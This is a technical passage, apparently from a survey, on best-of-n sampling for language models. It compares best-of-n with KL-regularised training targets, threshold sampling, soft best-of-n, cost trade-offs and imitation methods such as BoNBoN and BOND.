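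According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of mathematics, code and formal proof problems solved grows roughly as a power law with the number of samples. Schaeffer and colleagues later traced this to a heavy-tailed distribution of success probabilities across problems, so the failure rate can fall exponentially on each problem but only as a power law across a benchmark.

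*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) credits HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with introducing both pass@k and an unbiased way to estimate it. Like the rank-weight estimate by Schweisthal and colleagues, this method counts groups of stored completions. It calculates the share of groups of k that contain at least one correct completion. With 3 correct completions out of 10 and k = 2, the estimate is 24/45 ≈ 53%, while putting the observed 30% success rate into the formula would give 51%.

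No estimator works well when successes are very rare. If p = 0.1%, there is a 77% chance that all 256 attempts at a problem fail, so the problem would usually look impossible even though 1,000 fresh draws would solve it 63% of the time.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and warns that success with one sample and success with 256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the chance that a single sample is correct from 30% to 90% on half the problems, but lowers it from 2% to zero on the rest. Average success with one sample rises from 16% to 45%, while average success with 256 samples falls from over 99% to 50%. The original model would then be the better choice for best-of-256, even though the trained model is better at answering once.

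### Drawing until the score is good enough

Best-of-n always takes n draws, even if the first one is excellent. An alternative is to keep drawing until a completion's score reaches a threshold, then return that completion. Beirami and colleagues call this *rewind-and-repeat*. Let w be the probability that a reference draw reaches the threshold. Then:

- The expected number of draws is 1/w.
- The policy is the reference model restricted to completions that reach the threshold. Each of these becomes 1/w times as probable, so the KL divergence is log(1/w).
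- A fresh reference draw misses the threshold with probability 1 − w and loses. Otherwise both completions come from the same distribution and each has an even chance, so the win rate is 1 − w + w/2 = 1 − w/2.

The table compares this rule with best-of-4, assuming no ties.

| Rule | Expected draws | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| Accept the top 25% | 4 | 0.875 | 1.39 |
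| Accept the top 40% | 2.5 | 0.800 | 0.92 |
| Accept the top 53% | 1.9 | 0.735 | 0.64 |

With the same average number of draws, the threshold rule wins more often because it can stop early on lucky runs and continue on unlucky ones. Best-of-4 draws nothing from the top quarter 32% of the time and must then return a sample from below it. If rewards are normally distributed, accepting the top quarter gives an average gain of 1.27 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for best-of-4.

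At the same KL divergence, best-of-4 wins more often than the threshold rule. The threshold rule diverges from the reference model by excluding the lowest 47% of completions, but it doesn't favour an excellent completion over one that barely passes. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n offers a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while the threshold rule offers a better trade-off between reward and computation. They leave open how to combine the two.

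The threshold rule has practical drawbacks that don't show up in the average number of draws. With w = 1/4, about 6% of prompts need more than ten draws. Best-of-n can generate all its candidates at once, while the threshold rule must either wait for each result or generate some candidates it won't use. To set the threshold, a developer also has to know which scores each prompt can reach, which best-of-n doesn't require. The same score may be easy to reach on one prompt and impossible on another, where the program would never stop.

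When answers can be checked for correctness, the obvious threshold for stopping is a correct answer. If the reference model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, drawing until an answer passes takes 100 draws on average and always succeeds eventually, while best-of-100 succeeds only 63% of the time. A limit of n draws prevents endless runs and makes the policy exactly π^(n), because the first correct draw has the same distribution as any other correct draw. With n = 64, a model that succeeds half the time then needs two draws on average instead of 64, and one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs about 47.

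## Comparison with the distribution that KL-regularised training aims for

Most methods that train a language model on a reward start from the objective in the first section, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, exactly one policy maximises this objective, and it has a simple formula. This policy is the target of training, so best-of-n can be compared with it whether or not a real training run gets close.

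### The exponential tilt

The best policy is the *exponential tilt* of the reference model:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = average of exp(r(x, y)/β) under π_ref

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π_β/π_ref) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

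average reward − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π is the tilt and negative otherwise, so the tilt is the only optimum. Every other policy has a lower objective value, by β times its KL divergence from the tilt.

In the toy model with one good and one bad completion, the tilted distribution with β = 0.5 gives the good completion e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the bad one. It therefore produces the good completion 88% of the time and has a net value of 0.717. The two policies compared in the first section produce it 75% and 100% of the time and have lower net values, 0.685 and 0.653 respectively.

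A developer may prefer to limit the KL divergence to Δ instead of penalising it with weight β. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimum is again a tilt, with β chosen so that the divergence equals Δ. The tilts for different values of β therefore give the highest average reward available at each KL divergence. The paper also shows that if a policy stays within the limit and its average reward is within ε of the tilt's, its KL divergence from the tilt is at most ε/β.

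DPO (direct preference optimisation) shares this target with reinforcement learning, and trains a model on pairs of completions without a separate reward model. Gui and colleagues note that its optimum is the same tilt if the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes people's preferences.

### Weights from scores and weights from ranks

The KL-regularised target and best-of-n both multiply the reference density by an increasing function of the reward. This function is exp(r/β)/Z for the target and, in the continuous limit, n·Fⁿ⁻¹ for best-of-n, where F is the reward rank. Changing the gaps between scores without changing their order changes the target but not the best-of-n distribution.

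The example with poor, fair and excellent completions shows the difference. Their reference probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The scores change from row to row of the table, but the completions' ranking stays the same.

| Scores | Tilt with β = 1 | Best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.11, 0.61, 0.28 | 0.09, 0.72, 0.19 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.03, 0.43, 0.54 | 0.09, 0.72, 0.19 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.0001, 0.0007, 0.9991 | 0.09, 0.72, 0.19 |
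| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.72, 0.19 |

The second row doubles the scores, which a developer could offset by doubling β. In the third row, only the excellent completion's score changes, and no value of β restores the first row's probabilities. The tilt now returns the excellent completion almost every time, and its divergence from the reference model rises from 0.18 to 2.29 nats. In the last row, the scores are nearly equal, so the tilt barely differs from the reference model. Best-of-2 still diverges from the reference model as much as before, even though picking the higher-scoring completion barely raises the score.

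The tilt's sensitivity to scores is useful when a high score reflects a real difference in value, but when the score is an error, the tilt makes the wrongly scored completion much more probable. Suppose one completion in a million gets a score of 20 by mistake and all the others get 0. With β = 1, the tilt returns the faulty completion 99.8% of the time. Best-of-64 returns it 0.006% of the time, because it can't make any completion more than 64 times as probable as it is in a single sample.

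### When the two policies coincide

The best-of-n weight n·Fⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n − 1)·log F), so best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, with log F in place of the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). This implicit reward separates the worst completions much more sharply than the best ones, since it rises as much between ranks F = 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.5 and 1.

Best-of-n therefore matches the tilt of the actual reward whenever that reward is a linear function of log F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, if independent draws never have the same reward, the two can match exactly only in this case. The reward must then have a maximum, and the distance below the maximum must follow an exponential distribution. If the average distance is s, the tilt with parameter β is the same policy as best-of-n with n = 1 + s/β. Normally distributed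 rewards don't meet this condition because they have no maximum.

When a model has finitely many completions, best-of-n can come very close to the tilt. Balasundaram and Rameshwar consider d equally likely completions whose rewards follow the same logarithmic formula. For large d, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt is about n/(8(n − 2)d²). With n = 10 and d = 100, that is less than 0.00002 nats.

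Best-of-n also matches the tilt exactly when rewards are pass-or-fail, a case their theorem excludes because draws often tie. Both policies scale the probabilities of all correct completions by one factor and those of all incorrect ones by another, so some value of β makes them equal. That value depends on the prompt, so a fixed n corresponds to different values of β on easy and hard problems. Best-of-4 equals the tilt with β ≈ 0.37 if the model succeeds half the time, and with β ≈ 0.71 if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

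### The best win rate at a given KL divergence

Best-of-n has a claim to being optimal in its own right, if the aim is a high win rate. The argument by Gui and colleagues has five steps:

1. Comparisons between completions determine the reward only up to an increasing transformation. Such a transformation can change which policy has the higher average reward, but not which has the higher win rate, so win rate is the better measure of success.
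2. The KL divergence from the reference model measures unwanted changes in the model's other behaviour. The goal is therefore the highest win rate at each KL divergence.
3. If rewards are continuous, a completion with reward rank F beats a fresh reference draw with probability F. A policy's win rate is then the average of F over its outputs.
4. Maximising the average of F at a given KL divergence is the problem solved above, with F as the reward. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(c·F(y)), where a larger c allows a larger divergence.
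5. Under the reference model, F is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt. The optimal policy's win rate and KL divergence therefore depend only on c:

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

KL divergence = c · (win rate) − log((e^c − 1)/c)

When c is chosen so that the optimum has the same divergence as best-of-n, the optimum's win rate is only slightly higher. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.193 nats, which corresponds to c ≈ 2.29. The optimal win rate is then 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. Gui and colleagues find that this is the largest difference for any n. At n = 4 the win rates are 80.4% and 80%, and by n = 16 they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

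The two policies are so close because log F is approximately F − 1 when F is near 1. The best-of-n weight is then about n·exp((n − 1)(F − 1)), which has the same form as the optimal weight. The approximation is poor at low ranks, but for large n both policies rarely return low-ranked completions. Best-of-n is also much easier to use because it only requires finding the highest of n scores, while sampling from the exact optimum requires knowing or estimating each completion's reward rank.

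Each premise is open to question. The first assumes that comparisons show only how completions rank. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they also show the size of the reward gap, which is larger when a completion is preferred 95% of the time than when it is preferred 55% of the time. A developer who trusts that model has a reason to care about average reward as well.

The second premise is that KL divergence is a good measure of side effects, which Gui and colleagues themselves doubt. Their experiments showed large differences in response length that the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect. They see it as an advantage that best-of-n limits the divergence without estimating it. Training with an explicit penalty relies on an estimate, and the optimiser may exploit errors in that estimate.

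The third premise, continuous rewards, fails when completions tie or have substantial probabilities. If a tie counts as half a win, the optimal policy is a tilt of (F + F⁻)/2 instead of F. In the three-completion example, the highest win rate possible at best-of-4's divergence is 72.4%, while best-of-4 reaches 71.7%. The difference is still below one percentage point but about twice as large as in the continuous case, and the theorem does not bound it.

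### The best average reward at a given KL divergence

For a given KL divergence, average reward is highest when the reference distribution is tilted exponentially by the reward itself, and best-of-n can fall well short of this optimum. If scores are normally distributed, the tilt moves the whole distribution upwards without changing its spread. Best-of-n also narrows the distribution, and the best of four scores has a standard deviation 0.70 times that of a single score. The table compares policies with the same KL divergence and gives their gains in standard deviations of the score.

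| n | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, tilt | Highest possible win rate | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 67.0% | 67.6% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 2.34 | 2.52 |

The tilted distribution's gains equal the sub-Gaussian upper bound from the previous section, and best-of-n achieves more than 90% of those gains. Best-of-n has the higher win rate from n = 4 onwards. It rarely returns a below-average completion, but the tilted distribution returns exceptional completions more often.

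The shortfall can be much larger when one completion is far better than the others. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outcomes, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 returns them 32%, 50% and 19% of the time, while a tilt with the same KL divergence returns them 47%, 19% and 34% of the time. The average reward is 0.086 under the reference model, 0.239 under best-of-4 and 0.318 under the tilt, so best-of-4 achieves only about two thirds of the tilt's gain. Most of best-of-4's divergence comes from replacing the worst outcome with the middle one, which adds little reward. In this example, best-of-n doesn't come close to the tilts until n is about 50.

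The tilt can also achieve a larger total gain across prompts for the same total divergence. In the continuous limit, best-of-n moves equally far from the reference model on every prompt, while a tilt with a fixed β moves further on prompts where there is more to gain. Suppose scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats on each prompt and a total gain of 7.06. A tilt with the same total divergence has 0.37 nats on the first prompt and 3.30 on the second, for a total gain of 8.57. The larger total is an improvement only if a point of reward is worth the same on both prompts.

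### Long outputs and very many draws

Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why best-of-n had matched or beaten more elaborate training methods in plots of reward against KL divergence. They proved that the two policies become equivalent in a certain limit, under two strong assumptions. The model is *memoryless*, meaning that it draws each of the m tokens independently from the same distribution. The reward is *additive*, meaning that each token has its own score and the reward is the sum. If the number of draws is n = exp(mδ) for a fixed δ, then

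D_KL(best-of-n ‖ tilt) / m → 0 as m → ∞

where the tilt has a KL divergence of mδ from the reference model.

The proof is based on how often each token appears in a completion. The probability that a completion of m tokens has token frequencies t is roughly exp(−m·D_KL(t ‖ p)), where p is the model's token distribution. A sample of exp(mδ) completions can therefore be expected to include the frequencies whose divergence from p is below δ, and almost never any others. Best-of-n picks the completion with the highest reward, which is the same as maximising reward subject to a KL limit of δ per token, so the winner's token frequencies are close to those of the tilt.

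For example, suppose each token is good or bad with probability 1/2 and the reward is the number of good tokens. A tilt that makes each token good 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.020 nats per token, or about 10 nats over 500 tokens. This corresponds to n ≈ 24,000. The best of that many completions averages about 295 good tokens, and the tilt's completions average 300.

The average number of good tokens is similar under the two distributions, but the number typically varies by about 11 under the tilt and by only 3 or 4 under best-of-n. The total KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt is roughly 1 nat, or 0.002 nats per token. As outputs get longer, the divergence per token goes to zero, but the total grows approximately as half the logarithm of the length. Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that the two distributions must be close in KL divergence, but the theorem supports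 this only for the divergence per token.

In practice, the number of draws also doesn't grow exponentially with length. When the reward is additive, the total score of a long memoryless output is approximately normal, so the gains in the table above apply at fixed n. For the values of n shown, best-of-n's gain stays 7 to 10% below the tilt's, however long the output is.

Yang and colleagues also compared the policies numerically for single draws from a list of K outcomes, with random probabilities p and rewards log q, where q is another random distribution. With more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between the policies was below 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it was below 0.5 nats. The first result is less surprising if q consists of uniform random numbers rescaled to add up to 1, because the reward is then almost exactly a linear function of log F, which is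 the case where the two policies coincide.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar drop the assumption that tokens are independent and let each token depend on a fixed number of previous tokens. The reward is a sum of scores for pairs of adjacent states, where a state is the current window of tokens. They prove the same limit, again per token and with n = exp(mδ). Their assumption is more realistic, since language models have a limited context window. But the limit describes outputs much longer than that window, and most responses fit inside it. The reward must also be local, like a penalty for repeated words, which rules out checking whether the final answer is correct.

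Neither limit applies directly to a particular n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a bound for finite n, without any assumption about tokens. If rewards lie between −M and M, and the tilt's β is chosen so that its KL divergence from the reference model is log n, then

D_KL(best-of-n ‖ tilt) ≤ √(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) / √n

The proof first bounds the divergence by 1/β times the difference in average reward. It then writes the tilt's average reward as a weighted average over n reference draws. If the weights add up to 1, this average can't exceed the highest of the n rewards. Here the weights add up to 1 only approximately, and the error shrinks like 1/√n.

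The bound is too large to show that the policies are close for any number of draws that someone could use. As n grows, β must fall, which makes e^(2M/β) grow very fast. With uniformly distributed rewards and n = 16, the bound is about 10²⁰ nats, while the true divergence is 0.62. For any reward distribution, the tilt's divergence from the reference model can't exceed M²/(2β²), so M/β must be at least √(2·log n). Substituting this into the bound shows that it stays above 1 nat for every n from 2 to 10¹⁸.

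### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, the variant from the section on KL divergence, can come much closer to the tilt than ordinary best-of-n. It samples one of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). The temperature λ is the reciprocal of the λ in that section, so selection becomes stricter as λ falls. As λ grows, the policy approaches the reference model.

For a fixed λ, the policy approaches the tilt with β = λ as n grows. Each candidate's probability is its value of exp(r/λ) divided by the sum over all n candidates. Dividing this sum by n gives an average that estimates Z, and the estimate improves with more draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

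D_KL(tilt ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n)

where CV is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) under the reference model divided by its mean. The table applies this to the toy model with one good and one bad completion. The temperature makes the good completion's weight three times the bad one's, so the tilt gives the good completion 75% of the time.

| n | Good completion | KL divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-n | Bound |
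|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.131 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 69.4% | 0.008 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 72.4% | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The paper also claims that the divergence can't in general shrink faster than 1/n, and gives a two-outcome reward like this one as an example. But in the table, each doubling of n from n = 2 onwards cuts the divergence by a factor of more than four, so it shrinks roughly like 1/n², which contradicts the claim. The upper bound is still valid, but it is loose.

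If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound implies that the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 14 draws at λ = 0.5 and about 55,000 at λ = 0.1. Lower temperatures need more draws because the tilt then depends on rare, high-scoring completions, which a small set of candidates usually doesn't contain.

Soft best-of-n therefore has two parameters to set, λ, which determines the tilt the policy approaches, and n, which determines how close it gets. In the toy model with this λ, no number of draws raises the good completion's probability above 75%, whereas in ordinary best-of-n a larger n always makes selection stricter. Like β in training, the temperature λ must also suit the scale of the scores, which doesn't matter for ordinary best-of-n.

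In return, a developer can reach combinations of reward and KL divergence that best-of-n can't. In the example with three outcomes, the paper finds that soft best-of-n stays close to the highest possible average reward at its KL divergence, as long as λ isn't too small for the chosen n. Its average reward still can't exceed what always taking the best candidate would give. With four draws that limit is 0.239, so soft best-of-n can't match the tilt with an average reward of 0.318, which would require at least seven draws.

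This limit becomes severe for long outputs. Suppose a completion consists of 100 independent tokens, each like the toy model, and the reward is additive. The tilt then makes each token good 75% of the time, and its total KL divergence from the reference model is 13.1 nats. No rule for choosing among n complete outputs can produce a divergence above log n, so matching the tilted distribution takes at least 480,000 draws. Applying soft best-of-n to each token separately would come close with eight candidates per token, but it requires a score for every token.

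Von Neumann's rejection sampling, described in the first section, can produce the tilt exactly if it accepts each draw with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible score. This requires knowing r_max in advance, and the number of draws has no fixed limit.

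## Selecting without gradient updates: requirements, costs and comparison with fine-tuning

Training changes a model's weights step by step and may not reach the target distribution. Best-of-n sampling draws from its target π^(n) exactly, because π^(n) is defined as the distribution of the procedure's outputs. It requires n generations and n scorings for every request, even after many similar requests.

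### Access to the model

Best-of-n needs only samples and scores, not the model's weights, gradients or text probabilities, so a developer can run it through a commercial interface that returns only text. The interface must allow a temperature above 0 and generate a new answer each time instead of returning a stored one. The provider controls the reference model, so an unannounced update changes π_ref and therefore π^(n).

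Reinforcement learning needs more networks than best-of-n. For PPO, Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, a reward model and a value network, all the same size. The value network estimates the final reward while the summary is still unfinished. The KL penalty also required probabilities from the original model. At 6.7 billion parameters each, the four networks have 26.8 billion in total, and PPO updates the policy and the value network. Best-of-n uses only the original model and the reward model, and updates neither. DPO needs no reward or value network, but it still needs the model's weights and a set of compared completions.

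Training can also fail in ways that selection can't. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own parameters because updates to a shared network can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training, and separate networks clearly did better in their tests. Best-of-n has no learning rate or KL coefficient to set badly, though a faulty reward model can still make it choose bad text. Liu and colleagues add that best-of-n also works on models already trained with PPO or DPO.

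Best-of-n uses the reward only after the candidates have been generated, so a developer can change it from one request to the next. Fine-tuning builds the reward into the model's weights. In *Beyond Static Best-of-N*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend lists of items, using a reward equal to relevance plus λ times the list's diversity. Each value of λ produced a different policy. With best-of-n, each user could choose a λ, and the program would only have to rescore the candidates.

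Chen and colleagues also tried training on a fairness score alone, which measured how closely the genres in a list matched the user's history. Fairness improved, but the share of relevant items that the lists captured quickly fell towards zero. Best-of-n would have chosen among lists that the original model wrote for that user, so relevance would have fallen only if the fairer lists were less relevant.

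### The cost of a request

According to Sessa and colleagues, best-of-n takes roughly n times as much compute as generating a single answer. The ratio can be lower when prompts are long, because a server can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every candidate. For example, if processing the prompt and writing one answer each take one unit of compute, best-of-16 takes 17 units and a single answer takes 2, so the ratio is 8.5. Scoring the candidates takes additional compute, and the reward model must stay loaded even when no requests arrive.

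Waiting time does not have to grow in proportion to n. Chen and colleagues report 44.56 seconds for their base model, 89.12 for best-of-2 and 178.24 for best-of-4. These are exact multiples, so the times were apparently calculated as if candidates were generated one after another. If a server generates them in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one. But if one response in ten takes more than 20 seconds, 81% of best-of-16 requests will too.

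The model also learns nothing from earlier selections, so the thousandth request of a certain kind takes as much compute as the first. A fine-tuned model applies what it has learned to new prompts.

### When a training run pays for itself

Let C be the cost of training, g the cost of generating one answer and s the cost of scoring it. Best-of-n costs n(g + s) per request, and a trained model that answers once costs g. If the two give equally good answers, training pays for itself after

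C / (n(g + s) − g) requests.

Stiennon and colleagues needed 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost $15,360. Suppose also that generating an answer costs $0.001 and scoring it costs $0.0002.

| n | Extra cost per request | Requests to break even | Time at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.0014 | 11.0 million | 3 years |
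| 4 | $0.0038 | 4.0 million | 404 days |
| 16 | $0.0182 | 844,000 | 84 days |
| 64 | $0.0758 | 203,000 | 20 days |

At n = 16, a popular service would recover the cost of training within months, while one with 500 requests a day would take more than four years. Both methods need a reward model here, so the cost of collecting human comparisons cancels out. It would not cancel out against DPO, which can use the comparisons directly.

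These figures rise with the number of training runs. Gui and colleagues trained DPO with six values of β on one of their datasets. A developer who needed six full PPO runs to find a good setting would have to serve 5.1 million requests at n = 16 to recover the cost. A new base model also requires new training runs, while a developer can apply best-of-n to it immediately.

A fixed cost for scoring can instead favor training. Suppose the small service must rent a GPU for the reward model at $48 a day, instead of paying per score. With n = 16, it would spend an extra $55.50 a day on best-of-n, and training would pay for itself in about nine months. Training loses this advantage if the trained model also needs a rented GPU while the original model can be paid for per request.

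The most important assumption is that the trained model's single answers are as good as best-of-16 answers. If they are only as good as best-of-2 answers, the model saves only the cost of best-of-2, and the relevant figure is 11 million requests.

A developer can also use best-of-n only for requests that justify the expense, as in Lambert's example of related techniques in "Pro" chat products.

### Measured comparisons with PPO and DPO

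In an early comparison from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues varied n for best-of-n and the KL penalty for PPO. At the same average reward, labelers judged the two similar in quality, but PPO had moved further from the original model. They describe this result in two sentences and don't show the quality data. They calculated the KL for best-of-n with the usual formula, which gives an upper bound, so the true difference was at least as large as the one they found.

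PPO's target, the exponential tilt, reaches any given average reward with no more KL divergence than best-of-n. A PPO policy that needed more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same reward had therefore not reached its target. Amini and colleagues cite papers from 2022 and 2023 to support the broader claim that best-of-n performs about as well as reinforcement learning and DPO, or better.

Gui and colleagues compared best-of-n with DPO and IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected completions, measured relative to the reference model. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on a dialogue dataset and on the Reddit posts from OpenAI's summarisation project. An existing reward model was used both to rank the completions and to score the results, so the experiment doesn't show which responses people would prefer.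 Best-of-8 had a high win rate and changed response length little. DPO and IPO reached win rates comparable to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-8 only with settings that nearly doubled the average length.

In a 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct received ten items that a user had chosen and recommended the next ten. The table gives NDCG@5, which measures how well the first five recommendations match the user's later choices, with more weight on the top positions. BLADE is Chen and colleagues' method for imitating best-of-n, and "static imitation" is an earlier one based on the work of Amini and colleagues.

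| Method | Amazon CDs | Steam games | Goodreads books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0283 | 0.0357 | 0.0545 |
| DPO on pairs of lists | 0.0308 | 0.0325 | 0.0612 |
| ReRe (reinforcement learning) | 0.0345 | 0.0358 | 0.0584 |
| Static imitation | 0.0333 | 0.0384 | 0.0588 |
| BLADE | 0.0410 | 0.0393 | 0.0618 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.0380 | – | – |
| Best-of-4 | 0.0470 | – | – |

On the CD data, best-of-2 beat every trained model except BLADE, and best-of-4 beat them all. Static imitation achieved about half of best-of-2's improvement there. On the Steam data, DPO training made the model worse.

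But best-of-n had a large advantage in this test. Chen and colleagues describe it as choosing the list that scores highest on the metric itself, which requires knowing what the user went on to choose. The trained models had to recommend items without that information. A real recommender would also lack it and would have to use a learned score, so the figures for best-of-2 and best-of-4 are closer to an upper limit.

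The models in all three experiments are small by current standards, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The results also don't account for the extra compute that best-of-n uses on each request. If only one response can be generated per request, best-of-n is the same as the reference model, and any training that helps is better. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparing best-of-n with trained models not fully fair, and propose training a model to imitate best-of-n instead.

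### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is to run it on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the completions it returns. The loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over these prompts x and completions y. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best-of-n policy π^(n) minimises this loss. Gui and colleagues list several projects that trained on best-of-n samples, including Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models.

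In one set of experiments, fine-tuning on winners improved the reference model only marginally, partly because the available signal is small. Going from the reference model to a perfect imitation of π^(n) reduces the loss by exactly the KL divergence between them. For n = 8, this is about 1.20 nats per completion, or 0.012 nats per token for a 100-token response. Most of the loss comes from the ordinary unpredictability of text, so the model needs a lot of data to learn the small difference that selection makes.

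### Learning from the worst sample too

Best-of-n discards n − 1 completions for each prompt. BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, also uses the worst one. In the continuous limit, the log of the rank weight is log n + (n − 1)·log F. The best of eight samples has an average log-weight of 1.20, while the worst has an average of −16.95. Gui and colleagues derive a general formula for the average gap between the two:

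(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For both the best and the worst sample, the second loss takes the log of the sample's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. It subtracts the worst sample's value from the best sample's and penalises the squared difference between the result and a target, which is 18.15 for n = 8. This is the IPO loss with β set by a formula instead of by trial and error.

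The loss depends only on the gap, so a model can reduce it by making both samples less probable, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the loss on winners, which keeps the best samples probable. The winner loss has a weight of 0.005 and the gap loss has a weight of 0.995, which makes their contributions about equal.

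π^(n) does not minimize the gap loss, although Gui and colleagues state that it minimizes both losses. Under π^(n), the gap varies from one pair of samples to another, and only its average equals the target. Multiplying all the log-weights by a number slightly below 1 would therefore reduce the average squared error. For n = 2, the policy that minimizes the gap loss in the continuous limit is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(2F(y)). Its win rate is 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2, so the mistake makes little practical difference, at least for n = 2.

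With n = 8, BoNBoN reached a win rate of about 85% on the dialogue data and changed response length much less than DPO or IPO did. Exact best-of-8 wins 88.9% of the time when there are no ties, and exact selection would need between five and six samples to win 85% of the time. Making the calculated β five times larger or smaller either lowered the win rate substantially or changed response length more.

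Training took about three hours on three A100 GPUs, but generating the samples takes additional compute. Eight completions for each of the 106,754 training dialogues would make 854,032 completions. If scoring a completion takes a fifth as much compute as generating it, replacing best-of-8 with one answer would save enough to offset generating and scoring these samples after about 119,000 requests, regardless of how much compute each generation takes. That is slightly more than the number of training prompts, because creating the data means running best-of-8 once on each prompt. A service that already uses best-of-8 can avoid most of this extra compute by storing its best and worst samples.

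### Matching the distribution with reinforcement learning

Sessa and colleagues' BOND method minimises a weighted average of two KL divergences between the trained model and π^(n). The first is averaged over outputs of π^(n), and reducing it is the same as fine-tuning on winners. It heavily penalises missing any kind of completion that best-of-n returns, so the model can spread probability too widely. The second is averaged over the trained model's outputs. It penalises completions that best-of-n would rarely return, but it can make the model produce too few kinds of output.

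Ordinary reinforcement learning can reduce the second divergence. In the continuous limit, π^(n) is an exponential tilt with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), as the previous section showed. The only change needed in training is to replace the reward model's score with an estimate of log F, and the choice of n then sets the KL coefficient β.

Sessa and colleagues tested the two divergences on XSum, a dataset of news articles with short summaries, using a T5 language model and n = 8. An equal mix reduced both divergences and raised the average log-rank about as much as the second divergence alone. Fine-tuning only on winners did worse, which agrees with the result of Gui and colleagues.

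For larger n, BOND uses the staged training described earlier, in which the current model becomes the new reference model after a set number of steps. The length of training then determines the effective n, so the developer must decide when to stop. Sessa and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models with a version of this method and reported better benchmark results than with other reinforcement learning algorithms.

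Amini and colleagues call BOND's estimate of log F crude. Their own method, variational best-of-n, keeps the original reference model and aims directly at the chosen n. As Chen and colleagues write it, the objective is to maximise

average of (n − 1) · log F(y) − D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is a completion from the trained model. The first term replaces the log of the exact rank weight with a lower bound. In the continuous limit the two differ only by the constant log n, so the best policy is still π^(n).

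The approximation can fail badly when scores are tied. The earlier model succeeds once in a hundred attempts on a pass-or-fail task, and best-of-64 succeeds 47% of the time. The policy that maximises this objective succeeds only 1.9% of the time if the rank counts tied completions. If the rank counts only lower-scoring completions, the best policy always succeeds, because failures have a rank of zero. Chen and colleagues include ties in their definition but leave them out of their algorithm. Leaving ties out also requires a minimum rank, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

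### What the imitation loses

Ranks estimated from a fixed set of reference samples can't distinguish between completions that beat all of them. Chen and colleagues used 128 reference samples per prompt. If one new completion beats all 128 by a little and another by a lot, both get a rank of 1 and the same reward. This happens more often as training improves the model.

BLADE adds the trained model's own recent outputs to the comparison. Suppose two lists both beat all 128 reference samples, but one also beats 12 of 16 recent outputs, while the other beats only 8. If all samples count equally, their ranks are 140/144 ≈ 0.97 and 136/144 ≈ 0.94, so training can again favour the better list. In the experiments, recommendations kept improving after the version with a fixed comparison set had levelled off.

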